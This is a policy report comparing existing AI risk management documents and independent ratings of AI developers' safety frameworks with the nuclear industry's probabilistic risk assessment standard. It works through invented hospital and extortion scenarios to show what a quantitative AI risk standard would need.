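# Existing AI risk management documents as partial drafts of a quantitative risk standard

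## What a quantitative risk standard contains, and the four sources compared with it

A quantitative risk standard sets out what a numerical estimate of risk must contain before other people may rely on it. Nuclear engineers have used one for years. The accidents they study are too rare for a regulator to check an estimate such as "one accident in 100,000 years" by observation. The regulator can only check how the analyst arrived at the number, so both need agreed rules about what a sound analysis includes.

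No quantitative risk standard exists for the most advanced AI models. Developers test these models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and many publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks. Four kinds of text already cover parts of what a quantitative standard would contain: ISO/IEC 23894, an international guidance document; a US government profile on generative AI; the safety chapter of a European Union code of practice; and the ratings that independent groups give to developers' risk management. None of the four was written as a quantitative standard, so comparing them with one is slightly unfair, but the comparison shows which parts the writers of a future standard could copy and which they would have to write from scratch.

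### Risk as probability and severity

Safety engineers define risk by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a 1999 guide on safety, uses this definition. *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* (Deussen, 2022) lists it with several others, some of which include unexpected good outcomes as well as bad ones.

A usable estimate states both the probability of a loss and its size, not just their product. A one-in-ten chance each year of losing €20 million and a one-in-10,000 chance each year of losing €20 billion both average €2 million a year. A company could probably insure itself against the first and might not survive the second, but a reader who sees only "€2 million a year" cannot tell which one the analyst meant.

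Likelihood also needs a unit. Analysts of rare accidents usually give a frequency, the average number of events per year, because the frequencies of separate accidents can be added together. For rare events, the frequency is nearly equal to the yearly probability. If an event happens 0.1 times a year on average, and one occurrence doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. The two differ widely for more frequent events. At an average of 2 a year, the chance of at least one is about 86%.

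### Probabilistic risk assessment in a small example

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method that lists the ways harm can happen and calculates how likely and how severe each is. A nuclear plant makes a good example because the steps are easy to picture. The plant needs electricity to cool its reactor core, even after shutdown, and it normally draws that electricity from the grid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that:

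- the plant loses its grid connection once in 20 years (0.05 per year);
- each of its two emergency diesel generators fails to start 1 time in 50 (0.02);
- if both generators fail, the operators fail to restore power before the core overheats 1 time in 10 (0.1).

The frequency of core damage along this path is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.000002 per year, or once in 500,000 years. This sequence of events is a risk scenario. The structured account of its steps, to which the analyst attaches the numbers, is a risk model. A real PRA adds up the frequencies of a great many such sequences.

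A second analyst notices that the same crew maintains both of the plant's generators and that both burn fuel from the same tank, so whatever stops one may well stop the other. This analyst judges that when the first generator fails, the second fails 1 time in 10, and gets 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001 per year, or once in 100,000 years. That is five times the first figure. Both analysts multiplied correctly, but the first assumed that the generators fail independently, while the second looked for a common cause. Unless a rule requires analysts to look for common causes, a regulator who receives one of these figures cannot know whether the analyst did.

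A Level 1 PRA stops at damage to the reactor core, Level 2 follows the radioactive material as it escapes, and Level 3 works out the consequences for people and land. The main US standard covers Level 1 and one part of Level 2, the frequency of a "large early release", which roughly means a large escape of radioactive material before people nearby have had time to leave. The analyst calculates how often a defined bad outcome happens and does not count casualties. Severity therefore enters mainly through the choice of outcome. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) web page *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, last reviewed in March 2025, lists only a trial-use draft for Level 3 at ordinary reactors, although a 2021 standard for advanced reactors covers everything from the first failure to the radiological consequences. Even in the field with the most practice, the step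 from release to harm was standardized late. That step is most of the problem for AI, because a model causes harm through what people do with it or what it does itself in the world.

### How the nuclear standard is built

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) write the standard jointly. The 2022 edition, *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, has nine parts. Part 1 contains the rules that apply to every analysis, which cover scope, the use of expert judgment, peer review, new methods without a track record, and updating the PRA as the plant changes. It also has an appendix of about five pages that defines action verbs. These definitions matter because, when a requirement is only a sentence long, two teams that understand "evaluate" differently will do different work and both believe they complied.

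Seven of the other parts each cover one category of hazard: failures inside the plant, internal floods, internal fires, earthquakes, high winds, external floods, and all other hazards. Part 6 contains the rules for screening out hazards that are too small to need a full analysis.

Each hazard part is divided into technical elements, which are the main pieces of work, such as finding the events that can start an accident or estimating how often equipment fails. Each technical element has high-level requirements, which state general aims. Each high-level requirement has supporting requirements, the smallest numbered demands in the standard. A supporting requirement states one thing the analyst must do and a reviewer can check. The requirements for failures inside the plant alone fill almost fifty pages.

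Two real supporting requirements show why this level of detail is useful. Both appear in NRC's *Assessing the Technical Adequacy of the Advanced Light-Water Reactor Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2016), which gives guidance on applying the 2009 edition of the standard to reactors not yet built. One concerns recovery actions, the steps operators take to bring failed equipment back. An analyst working at the lowest grade of rigour may leave them out. In the example above, that removes the final factor of 0.1 and raises the second analyst's figure from once in 100,000 years to once in 10,000. NRC staff accept this omission because it makes the plant look more dangerous than it is.

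The other concerns expert judgment. The lowest grade does not require the analyst to limit its use. This shortcut does not reliably err on the safe side, because an expert's guess can be too low as easily as too high. NRC staff therefore want applicants to meet the next grade on that requirement, or the one above it if the next grade also requires nothing.

These grades are called capability categories, and the 2009 edition has three. Scope, detail, realism and the use of plant-specific data generally increase from Category I to Category III. The NRC describes the range as running from "less detailed, more generic" through the state of practice to the state of the art. The categories grade the analysis, not how capable or dangerous the reactor is, whereas "capability" in AI usually means what a model can do. Each requirement is graded separately, so the same PRA can reach Category II on one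 and Category I on another. The category needed depends on the decision the analysis supports. Operating plants that apply for voluntary changes to their licences typically need Category II, while Category I is generally enough for certifying a new design.

The 2009 edition was written for plants with decades of operating history, and many of its supporting requirements assume that the analyst can use the plant's own failure data, read its procedures, interview its trainers and walk through the building. An applicant with a new design can do none of this. In the 2016 guidance, NRC staff still applied the standard to such applicants, but went through it requirement by requirement and marked which ones an applicant could meet as written, which needed clarification and which did not apply. Applicants may use general design information and general industry practice where specific information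 is missing, and the staff added supporting requirements across the technical elements for documenting the resulting assumptions and uncertainties.

The staff also found that a screening threshold that is sensible for an old plant can be orders of magnitude higher than the total risk of a much safer new one. An analyst who applies that threshold to the new plant would screen out the hazards that matter most.

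An AI developer about to release a model similarly has little or no operating history for that model, and has no equivalent of the reactor industry's common practice to fall back on. The nuclear precedent suggests that missing data is a reason to add requirements about assumptions, but it does not show that the resulting numbers would be good.

### How the US regulator relies on it

A standard of this kind matters only if somebody with authority accepts work done to it. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3, 2020) explains how the agency accepts a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Acceptance rests on the staff's published position on what a PRA must contain, a consensus standard that the staff have endorsed, and a peer review in which qualified people compare the PRA with that standard and record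 the PRA's strengths and weaknesses. If all three are in place, NRC reviewers do not have to examine the whole PRA in depth, and they concentrate on the key assumptions and the peer reviewers' concerns. The staff's endorsement includes exceptions and clarifications to individual requirements. It also lags behind new editions of the standard. Revision 3 endorses the 2009 edition, and in March 2025 the NRC was still planning the revision that it expects will endorse the 2022 edition.

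The arrangement is partly voluntary and partly mandatory. Nobody has to follow a regulatory guide, and the NRC will consider other methods that give a sufficient basis for its findings. But US regulations require the holder of a combined licence, which covers both building and running a reactor, to produce a PRA before first loading fuel. That PRA must cover the starting events and operating modes for which NRC-endorsed standards existed a year before the scheduled loading date, and the holder must upgrade it every four years. A professional society's voluntary standard therefore determines the scope of a legal duty. This arrangement took years to develop. The NRC adopted its policy of using PRA more widely in 1995, and the edition of the standard that it now endorses dates from 2009.

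### The four texts on AI risk

ISO/IEC 23894 looks most like a standard but has the least force of the three official texts. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in 2023 as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management*. Their joint committee on artificial intelligence, SC 42, wrote it for any organisation that develops, produces, deploys or uses AI, from a frontier developer to a bank with a chatbot. Deussen, the document's editor and a standards officer at Microsoft, warned a workshop in November 2022 that it is guidance only, with no requirements and no basis for certifying that a company has followed it.

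The document copies the layout of ISO 31000, ISO's general guideline on managing risk of any kind, clause by clause. Clause 4 covers principles, Clause 5 the management framework (leadership, roles, resources) and Clause 6 the process of assessing, treating, monitoring and recording risk. Three annexes list common objectives, sources of risk and the stages of an AI system's life. The committee added guidance on AI in some places and elsewhere refers the reader back to ISO 31000. It added nothing to the ISO 31000 principle that risk management should be structured and comprehensive. The ISO/IEC table's entry for that principle is "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018." ISO 31000's reason for the principle is that it helps to make results consistent and comparable, which is close to the whole purpose of a quantitative standard.

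The subclause on risk analysis, the step where an organisation estimates likelihood and consequences, takes up only about a page. The document primarily addresses risks to the organisation. Deussen explains that it covers harm to individuals, society or the environment as part of the organisation's own risk management. An analyst who wants to estimate how many people outside the organisation a model might harm has to apply the document somewhat beyond its intended scope.

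The first edition, from February 2023, still appears to be current in December 2026. In January 2024 the Slovenian standards institute circulated the same text as a draft European standard, which would widen its reach.

The US text comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidance and does not regulate AI companies. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) groups its advice under the functions govern, map, measure and manage. A "profile" applies the framework to a particular field. This report compares the generative AI profile, NIST AI 600-1 ("the Profile"), published on 26 July 2024. It identifies risks that are distinctive of generative AI and suggests actions to address them. Each organisation chooses the actions that fit its goals and priorities. NIST's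 *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the framework as intended for voluntary use, and the Profile's suggested actions are also non-binding.

NIST invites organisations to choose among the Profile's suggested actions according to their own priorities, whereas an analyst who skips an applicable supporting requirement in the ASME/ANS standard has to explain the gap to a peer reviewer.

NIST is revising the framework, but no revised version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The content disclosed so far has little to do with numbers. According to NIST's notice on the revision, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 ordered the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for another profile, on AI in critical infrastructure.

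Readers looking for these documents may be confused by a change in terminology. NIST's topic page on AI, first published in 2017 and last modified on 30 September 2026, is now titled *Super intelligence*. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, President Trump issued an executive order in September 2026 instructing federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The page still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

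The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and heavier duties where a model carries systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 describes one way to fulfil those duties. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025) reported that thirteen independent experts drew up the code and that it has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two apply to all providers of general-purpose models, and the Safety and Security chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk. Only that chapter is relevant here, so "the Code" refers to it from now on.

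The experts divided each chapter of the Code into commitments, and each commitment into measures that specify what a signatory will do. The commitments roughly follow the order of a risk process, in which the provider writes a safety framework, identifies and analyses systemic risks, decides whether they are acceptable, puts safeguards in place and reports to the authorities. On paper, the commitments resemble high-level requirements and the measures resemble supporting requirements. The comparison covers whether the measures are as checkable as supporting requirements.

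Signing the Code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may demonstrate compliance with the Act by other appropriate methods. Signatories gain legal certainty because the European Commission accepts that providers can rely on the Code to comply with the Act's obligations for models with systemic risk. Nuclear operators are in a similar position under Regulatory Guide 1.200. In both cases, a company may use a method other than the approved one, but it then has to explain more to the regulator.

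In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were not on the list. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the AI Act if they offer such a model in the EU.

Nobody could enforce those duties for the first year, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office, the Commission body in charge, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In an analysis from early December, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first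 requests for information*, the lawyer Mätzler remarks that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. A request for information does not decide whether a risk estimate is good enough. But of the four texts, only the Code addresses duties that a regulator can enforce with powers like these, so its vague passages are the most likely to acquire a precise meaning through use.

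The fourth source is independent ratings of how well AI developers manage risk. Groups such as the French nonprofit SaferAI base these ratings on what the companies publish. Developers don't have to take part or respond, and a bad score has no legal consequence. But raters have to give a number or a grade and be able to defend it if the company objects, so their criteria tend to be more specific than official guidance about what good practice looks like. This makes the criteria useful to someone drafting a standard.

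### Present, partial and absent

Because the texts differ so much, we use the supporting requirement as a common measure and rate each text on each thing a quantitative standard should demand. A demand is present if the text names an action and a checkable result, partial if it names the action but leaves the method or the result open, and absent if it contains nothing usable on the point.

For example, one requirement is that an analyst estimate how often a harm will happen. It would count as present in a document with the wording "Estimate the frequency of each scenario per year, give a range around the estimate, and record the data behind each step," because a second person could check the analyst's file and answer yes or no on each item. It would be partial if the wording were "Assess the likelihood of each risk," and absent if the document gave only a general reminder that AI can have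 serious consequences.

ISO/IEC 23894 is an example of the middle verdict. In Deussen's outline of the process, an organisation setting its risk criteria should decide how to define and measure consequences and likelihood. This is a sensible action, but a company could follow the guidance equally well by using frequencies per year or three boxes labelled low, medium and high.

The verdicts assess wording, not legal force, so a non-binding rating criterion can be marked present while a duty backed by fines is marked partial. They also don't measure how developers behave, since a company may do careful numerical work that no document requires. Some cases will be borderline, mostly between present and partial, where the result can be checked in principle but the text gives little guidance on how to check it.

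### The six working parts

A quantitative standard for AI would need rules on at least six things: scenarios, evidence, estimates, safeguards, acceptance limits and review. The ASME/ANS standard has a fairly clear counterpart to each of these except acceptance limits. It has rules for producing a risk estimate but doesn't set how high the estimate may be. The NRC covers decisions in separate guides, such as the one on changes to a plant's licensing basis. One reason to treat limits as part of the standard here is that AI developers usually write their own limits into the same safety framework that describes their tests.

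An invented example illustrates the six parts. A developer is about to release an AI model and worries that criminal groups will use it to break into hospital networks. Its analysts define the harm as a hospital closing for at least a week, which costs about €20 million. They expect 40 groups a year to try. They think 1 in 4 groups will get useful help from the model despite the safeguards, 1 in 10 of those will break into a hospital's network, and 1 in 10 break-ins will close the hospital. That gives 40 × 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 closures a year, or one every ten years on average, and an average loss of €2 million a year.

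The arithmetic is trivial and every input is open to challenge. The table shows where each challenge belongs.

| Working part | What the analyst has to settle | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Which sequences of events lead from the model to a defined harm, and which ones the analysis leaves out | Why hospitals and not water utilities? Does the path have a step between break-in and closure that the analysts missed? |
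| Evidence | Which tests, incidents or other data support each number | Did anybody test whether the model helps a real attacker, or only whether it answers exam questions about hacking? |
| Estimates | How evidence becomes a probability and a severity, and how uncertain both are | Is "1 in 10" a measured rate or a guess, and could it be 1 in 3? How many closures would happen without the model? |
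| Safeguards | How much each protective measure lowers the risk, and what remains | Does the "1 in 4" still hold after attackers have had six months to practise? |
| Acceptance limits | How much risk is tolerable, and who decides | Is one closure in ten years acceptable, and to whom? |
| Review | Who checks the analysis, against what, and when the developer has to redo it | Would an outsider with the file reach a similar figure, and does the figure survive the next model update? |

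## How independent ratings turn risk management principles into scored criteria

The most detailed rating of AI developers' risk management comes from SaferAI. In a December 2025 study, later revised, its researchers scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies, ranging from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to smaller developers such as Cohere and G42. All twelve had published a framework, as they promised to do at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Six other companies, including Mistral AI, made the same promise but had not published a framework, so they were not scored.

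The researchers read only the frameworks. For SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, they had used everything the companies made public, including research papers and model cards (documents that describe a model's tests and limits). They narrowed the scope because a framework is a formal commitment, while a paper may describe something a company did once. The broader scope would also have favored companies that publish a lot.

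### Where the criteria come from

SaferAI took its criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which adapts practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation to AI. The framework divides the work into identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (mostly through safeguards), and governance, meaning who decides and who checks.

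Their proposal links an acceptable level of risk to things a developer can measure. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. It then chooses two measurable stand-ins, a key risk indicator for the level of risk and a key control indicator for how well the safeguards work. Once a model crosses a threshold on the risk indicator, the safeguards must reach a matching threshold on the control indicator.

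In the hospital example, the developer expects 0.1 closures a year if 1 in 4 criminal groups gets useful help from the model. Suppose it will tolerate only one closure in 20 years, or 0.05 a year. The safeguards then have to hold the share of groups that get help to 1 in 8, which is the control threshold, because 40 × 0.125 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.05. The risk indicator might be the model's success rate in simulated break-ins, since a model that always fails at these probably needs no special safeguards against this scenario.

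When SaferAI presented the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, it said it had not yet made the framework "fully adequate", to keep it readable for people in AI. Even a score of 100% would therefore mean meeting a deliberately simplified version.

Each of the four components became a dimension of the rating, worth a quarter of the overall score. The researchers split the dimensions into 65 criteria, each with its own weight and a short checklist of what the framework should contain.

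The weights show that this is not a rating of numerical risk analysis. Under one criterion, a company should assign each risk scenario a probability and a severity, publish them, and prioritize the worst combinations. When the weights are multiplied together, this criterion makes up 0.6% of the overall score, while "Strong tone from the top", which rewards language showing the company's commitment to managing risk, makes up 0.8%. Other criteria, mainly those on risk tolerance and thresholds, also reward numbers but don't specify how an analyst should turn test results into a probability.

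### One criterion from checklist to score

The criterion on evaluation frequency is a good example of the scoring. A model can become more capable after its developer has tested it, for instance because somebody connects it to better tools, so old test results may understate what it can do. The checklist has three items:

- the company commits to repeating its tests regularly, with full effort to bring out the model's abilities;
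- it sets the interval both in calendar time and by growth in the computing power used for training;
- it gives clear reasons for the interval.

A researcher looks for the relevant passages in a framework and chooses one of seven scores: 0% if the framework never mentions the subject, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for partial coverage, 50% for moderate, 75% for substantial, 90% for excellent, and 100% for the highest possible standard. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

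Anthropic received 100% on this criterion. Version 2.2 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, calls for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) or after six months of improvements made since training. Naver, which repeats its tests every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance, received 90%. Google DeepMind, which promises only "regular" evaluations, received 10%, and OpenAI received 0%. The criterion makes up 1.25% of the overall score.

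Those full marks are debatable, because the researchers' written rationale covers the two triggers but gives no reasons for choosing fourfold or six months, although the checklist calls for clear reasoning. Among the passages they quote, the closest to a reason is Anthropic's explanation that it counts in calendar time because it has no better way to measure improvements after training. Anthropic had also lengthened the interval from three months to six. This did not lower its score, because a company earns credit for stating an interval and the checklist sets no maximum.

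One researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two others then checked whether all the scores were well reasoned and consistent across companies. The team published more than 100,000 words explaining its scores for roughly 100 pages of frameworks, with quotations for each score, so outsiders can look up the basis for any score.

### The results and the peer ceiling

Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company reaches 50% in any dimension. The researchers deliberately set a high standard, based on what they would expect in industries with decades of practice, so low scores in a young field are not surprising.

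| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
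| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The peer ceiling in the last row is the score of an imaginary company that matches the best commitment any of the twelve has made on each criterion. The researchers calculate it by taking the highest score on each criterion and applying the usual weights. Oversight, for example, has two equally weighted criteria. OpenAI and Naver share the highest score for a board committee on risk, 90%, and Anthropic has the highest for an oversight body outside the board, 75%. The oversight ceiling is the average, about 83%, although no real company scored above 50% on oversight.

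The overall ceiling is 54%, three times the median. The researchers conclude that companies could improve a lot by copying one another. That seems right for what companies write down, but the ceiling may overstate what a leading developer would be willing to promise. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five the study counts as leading developers. The researchers acknowledge that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

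The ceiling is highest for governance, at 75%, and lowest for risk analysis and evaluation, at 39%. The latter contains the criteria on risk tolerance and thresholds, so the writers of a quantitative standard would find the least to copy for the part they most need. The researchers suggest that this is because companies can borrow board committees and audits from banking or aviation, whereas good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. The scores can't confirm this, because the ceiling would be just as low if companies had such methods but kept them confidential.

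### How far a criterion resembles a supporting requirement

A SaferAI criterion closely resembles a supporting requirement in the nuclear standard. It is numbered, covers one subject and falls under a broader heading that explains its purpose. A second reader can check the framework for the same items and compare results.

The raters also pay attention to verbs, as the nuclear standard's writers do. Google DeepMind formerly wrote in its framework that a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) "will be updated" in light of new testing. In the next version, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", and its score on monitoring its safeguards fell.

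On a few criteria, a company can earn credit either for its own description and proof of its security measures or for a strong outside check of them, whichever scores higher. A standard could include the same rule for developers who would rather show their evidence to an auditor than publish it.

The biggest difference is that nobody has set a pass mark for these percentages, whether for releasing a model or for anything else. A nuclear peer reviewer records a shortfall on each requirement separately, whereas SaferAI's overall score is an average, so Anthropic's 49% for governance offsets its 21% for risk analysis. An average may fairly summarize a company's efforts, but a regulator can't use it to decide whether to rely on a particular risk estimate.

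A percentage also depends on the checklist used. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence earlier rated company policies against 42 practices that the UK government had listed in 2023, and the best company met 82% of them. The gap between that score and SaferAI's 34% is very little evidence that companies' risk management had become worse, because the raters assessed different things.

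The grades are also defined less precisely than capability categories. A nuclear analyst can read what Category II requires on a particular point. The difference between "partially" addressed (25%) and "moderately" addressed (50%) is less clear, and SaferAI's researchers accept that reasonable evaluators might disagree about it.

A standard can still reuse the criteria. A criterion can count as present even if every company fails it. For example, all twelve companies scored 0% for stating a risk tolerance as a numerical probability and severity, but the requirement is clear enough to copy.

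### What the scores leave out

SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they score written commitments, not practice, so a company with careful internal procedures but a short framework can score below one that promises a lot and does little. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share evaluation results.

The ratings also don't measure whether a commitment is any good. A company can earn credit for defining a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring auditors without the necessary expertise. In the hospital example, the developer could score well by publishing its scenario, method and threshold even if the "1 in 4" figure was far off. A reviewer applying a quantitative standard would have to check the analysis itself.

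The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to draft one of the frameworks it rated, G42's, which came third with 24%, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. This doesn't show that they favoured G42, because a company that takes SaferAI's advice will tend to write what SaferAI looks for. The published rationale also lets others check the scores. A formal review scheme should still assign G42 a different reviewer.

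The study's assessment period also closed before Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the new version drops the commitment to pause if Anthropic can't put the required safeguards in place in time, and adds Risk Reports, which assess overall risk. Anthropic had scored 50% on the criterion for pausing, which makes up 3.25% of the total. Losing all of that credit would lower its total by about 1.6 percentage points, enough to put it behind OpenAI, although Anthropic might regain some points for the Risk Reports.

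Scores have also changed for less obvious reasons. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered an earlier round of SaferAI ratings from July 2025, which already used 65 criteria and the scale from 0% to 100%. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published detailed scores on these criteria the same month. Meta scored 36% in the institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) and 33% in its *Risk Identification* (2025), compared with 27% and 23% in SaferAI's later study.

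SaferAI's researchers name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during the study, so Meta's lower scores most likely reflect a stricter reading of the same text. Meta's overall score fell only from 22% to 21%, so its scores in the other two dimensions must have risen by nearly as much. A change of nine or ten points within a dimension is large when the median company scores 18% overall.

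SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, so the figures in the table, which come from the study, are not the companies' current ratings.

### Other ways to rate the same companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses expert judgment rather than fixed weights like SaferAI's. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit.

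The Future of Life Institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the domains, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. Anthropic leads with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral comes last with 0.33. Anthropic had the best score in every domain in the December 2025 edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index*, but OpenAI has since overtaken it in risk assessment.

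The risk assessment domain covers something SaferAI leaves out, namely what companies actually did to test their current flagship models. It has six indicators:

- tests for dangerous capabilities;
- the effort made to bring out a model's full abilities in those tests;
- human uplift trials, which compare how well people perform a harmful task with and without the model;
- independent review of the company's own evaluations;
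- testing by outsiders before release;
- bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting weaknesses.

These indicators concern evidence and review. None of them requires a company to estimate a probability or the size of a loss, so a company could probably get an A in this domain without estimating any risk. In the hospital example, an uplift trial could help support the "1 in 4" figure, but no indicator covers how many groups will try or how often a break-in closes a hospital.

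Letting experts choose their own weights has advantages, since a fixed formula can give too much credit for trivial things. But the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't trace a domain grade back to each expert's reading of the evidence, as readers of SaferAI's ratings can. The institute acknowledges the tension between expert discretion and consistent grades. SaferAI's criteria are more useful for drafting a standard, while the institute's index is a better source on what companies have done.

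AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, also covers more than the frameworks, and the index uses its record of companies' safety research. As of July 2026, Stein-Perlman had not updated it since September 2025, so it did not cover later changes such as Anthropic's new policy.

A 2024 rubric by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, associated with GovAI, grades frameworks from A to F on each of seven criteria, with 21 indicators in total. The criteria include credibility and robustness, so a grader has to judge whether following the framework would keep risks acceptable, a question SaferAI avoids. Judging this gets closer to what matters, but two graders would probably find it harder to agree. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung suggest applying the rubric through surveys, audits or the Delphi method, in which experts revise their judgments after seeing one another's.

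### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study. Google DeepMind ranked above Meta in the other ratings and in SaferAI's own first round, which the 2024 news report *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* covered.

| Rating | What the raters considered | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, October 2024 | All public documents | "Weak" | "Very weak" |
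| SaferAI study, December 2025, later revised | Safety frameworks only | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | Wider evidence, including safety research | 20% | 5% |
| Future of Life Institute, Summer 2026, overall | Public evidence and a survey, six domains | 2.01 | 1.32 |
| Future of Life Institute, Summer 2026, safety frameworks only | Published frameworks | C | C− |

SaferAI's researchers attribute the difference to what raters count. Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's is worded to leave more to the company's discretion. Raters who also count research and model cards give Google DeepMind credit for work that its framework doesn't promise.

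This probably explains most of the difference, but other factors complicate the comparison. Meta published its framework only in February 2025, so the first SaferAI ratings could not have credited it for one. The Future of Life Institute's experts also put Google DeepMind slightly ahead even when they graded frameworks alone, using indicators and evidence that came largely from SaferAI. Companies had revised their frameworks by then, which may account for some of the difference. The experts could also give less weight to wording and more to features such as Google DeepMind's security levels, which one of them praised.

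In SaferAI's study, the two companies are practically tied, with Meta slightly ahead. The criterion on publishing risk models makes up 4% of the overall score, and Meta received 50% on it. If the researchers had given Meta 25%, the next step down, its overall score would have fallen by one point and it would have lost its lead.

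## Describing scenarios and modelling the path to harm

Before an analyst can quantify a risk, someone has to describe how the harm would come about. In a quantitative standard, this description should define the harm, list the events that can start the path to it, set out the steps in between, and explain why the analyst left anything out.

The harm must be defined precisely enough that two people looking at the same year would count the same cases. For example, "a hospital closes for at least a week" meets this requirement, unlike "a serious cyberattack".

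The nuclear standard from ASME and the ANS has a useful method for describing starting events. It distinguishes a hazard, such as earthquakes, from an initiating event, a disturbance that challenges the plant's control and safety systems. Analysts sort earthquakes into bins by strength, because strength largely determines what happens next. In the standard's illustration, a weak earthquake might at most lead operators to shut the reactor down by hand. A moderate one would most likely cut the plant off from the grid, and a very strong one would probably also damage pipework and let coolant escape. If an earthquake could have several effects, the analyst assigns each a conditional probability and multiplies it by the frequency of earthquakes in that bin.

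An AI risk analyst could sort attackers by skill in the same way. A model may help a novice a lot and an expert very little, so a single average across all attackers would describe neither.

### An invented extortion scenario

The hospital example was small enough to fit in a paragraph. From here on, a second invented example replaces it. Criminal groups make 200 attempts a year to extort money from a defined class of companies by attacking their computer systems, and a newly released AI model raises the groups' success rate. The analysts' scenario record might look like this:

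| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Companies covered | Companies in one country with 100 to 1,000 employees |
| Harm | One attempt costs a company at least €100,000, counting any payment, lost business and repairs |
| Starting event | A group begins an attempt against one of these companies (200 a year) |
| Steps | The group breaks into the company's systems; the break-in causes the defined loss |
| Baseline | The success rate of the same attempts if the groups did not have the model |
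| Left out | Any change in the number of attempts (no data yet); losses to the company's customers (outside the defined harm); companies using the model to defend themselves (needs its own analysis) |

The baseline is included because some attempts would succeed without the model. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) for generative AI (the Profile) makes the same point in a footnote: "The notion of harm presumes some baseline scenario" that the model makes worse.

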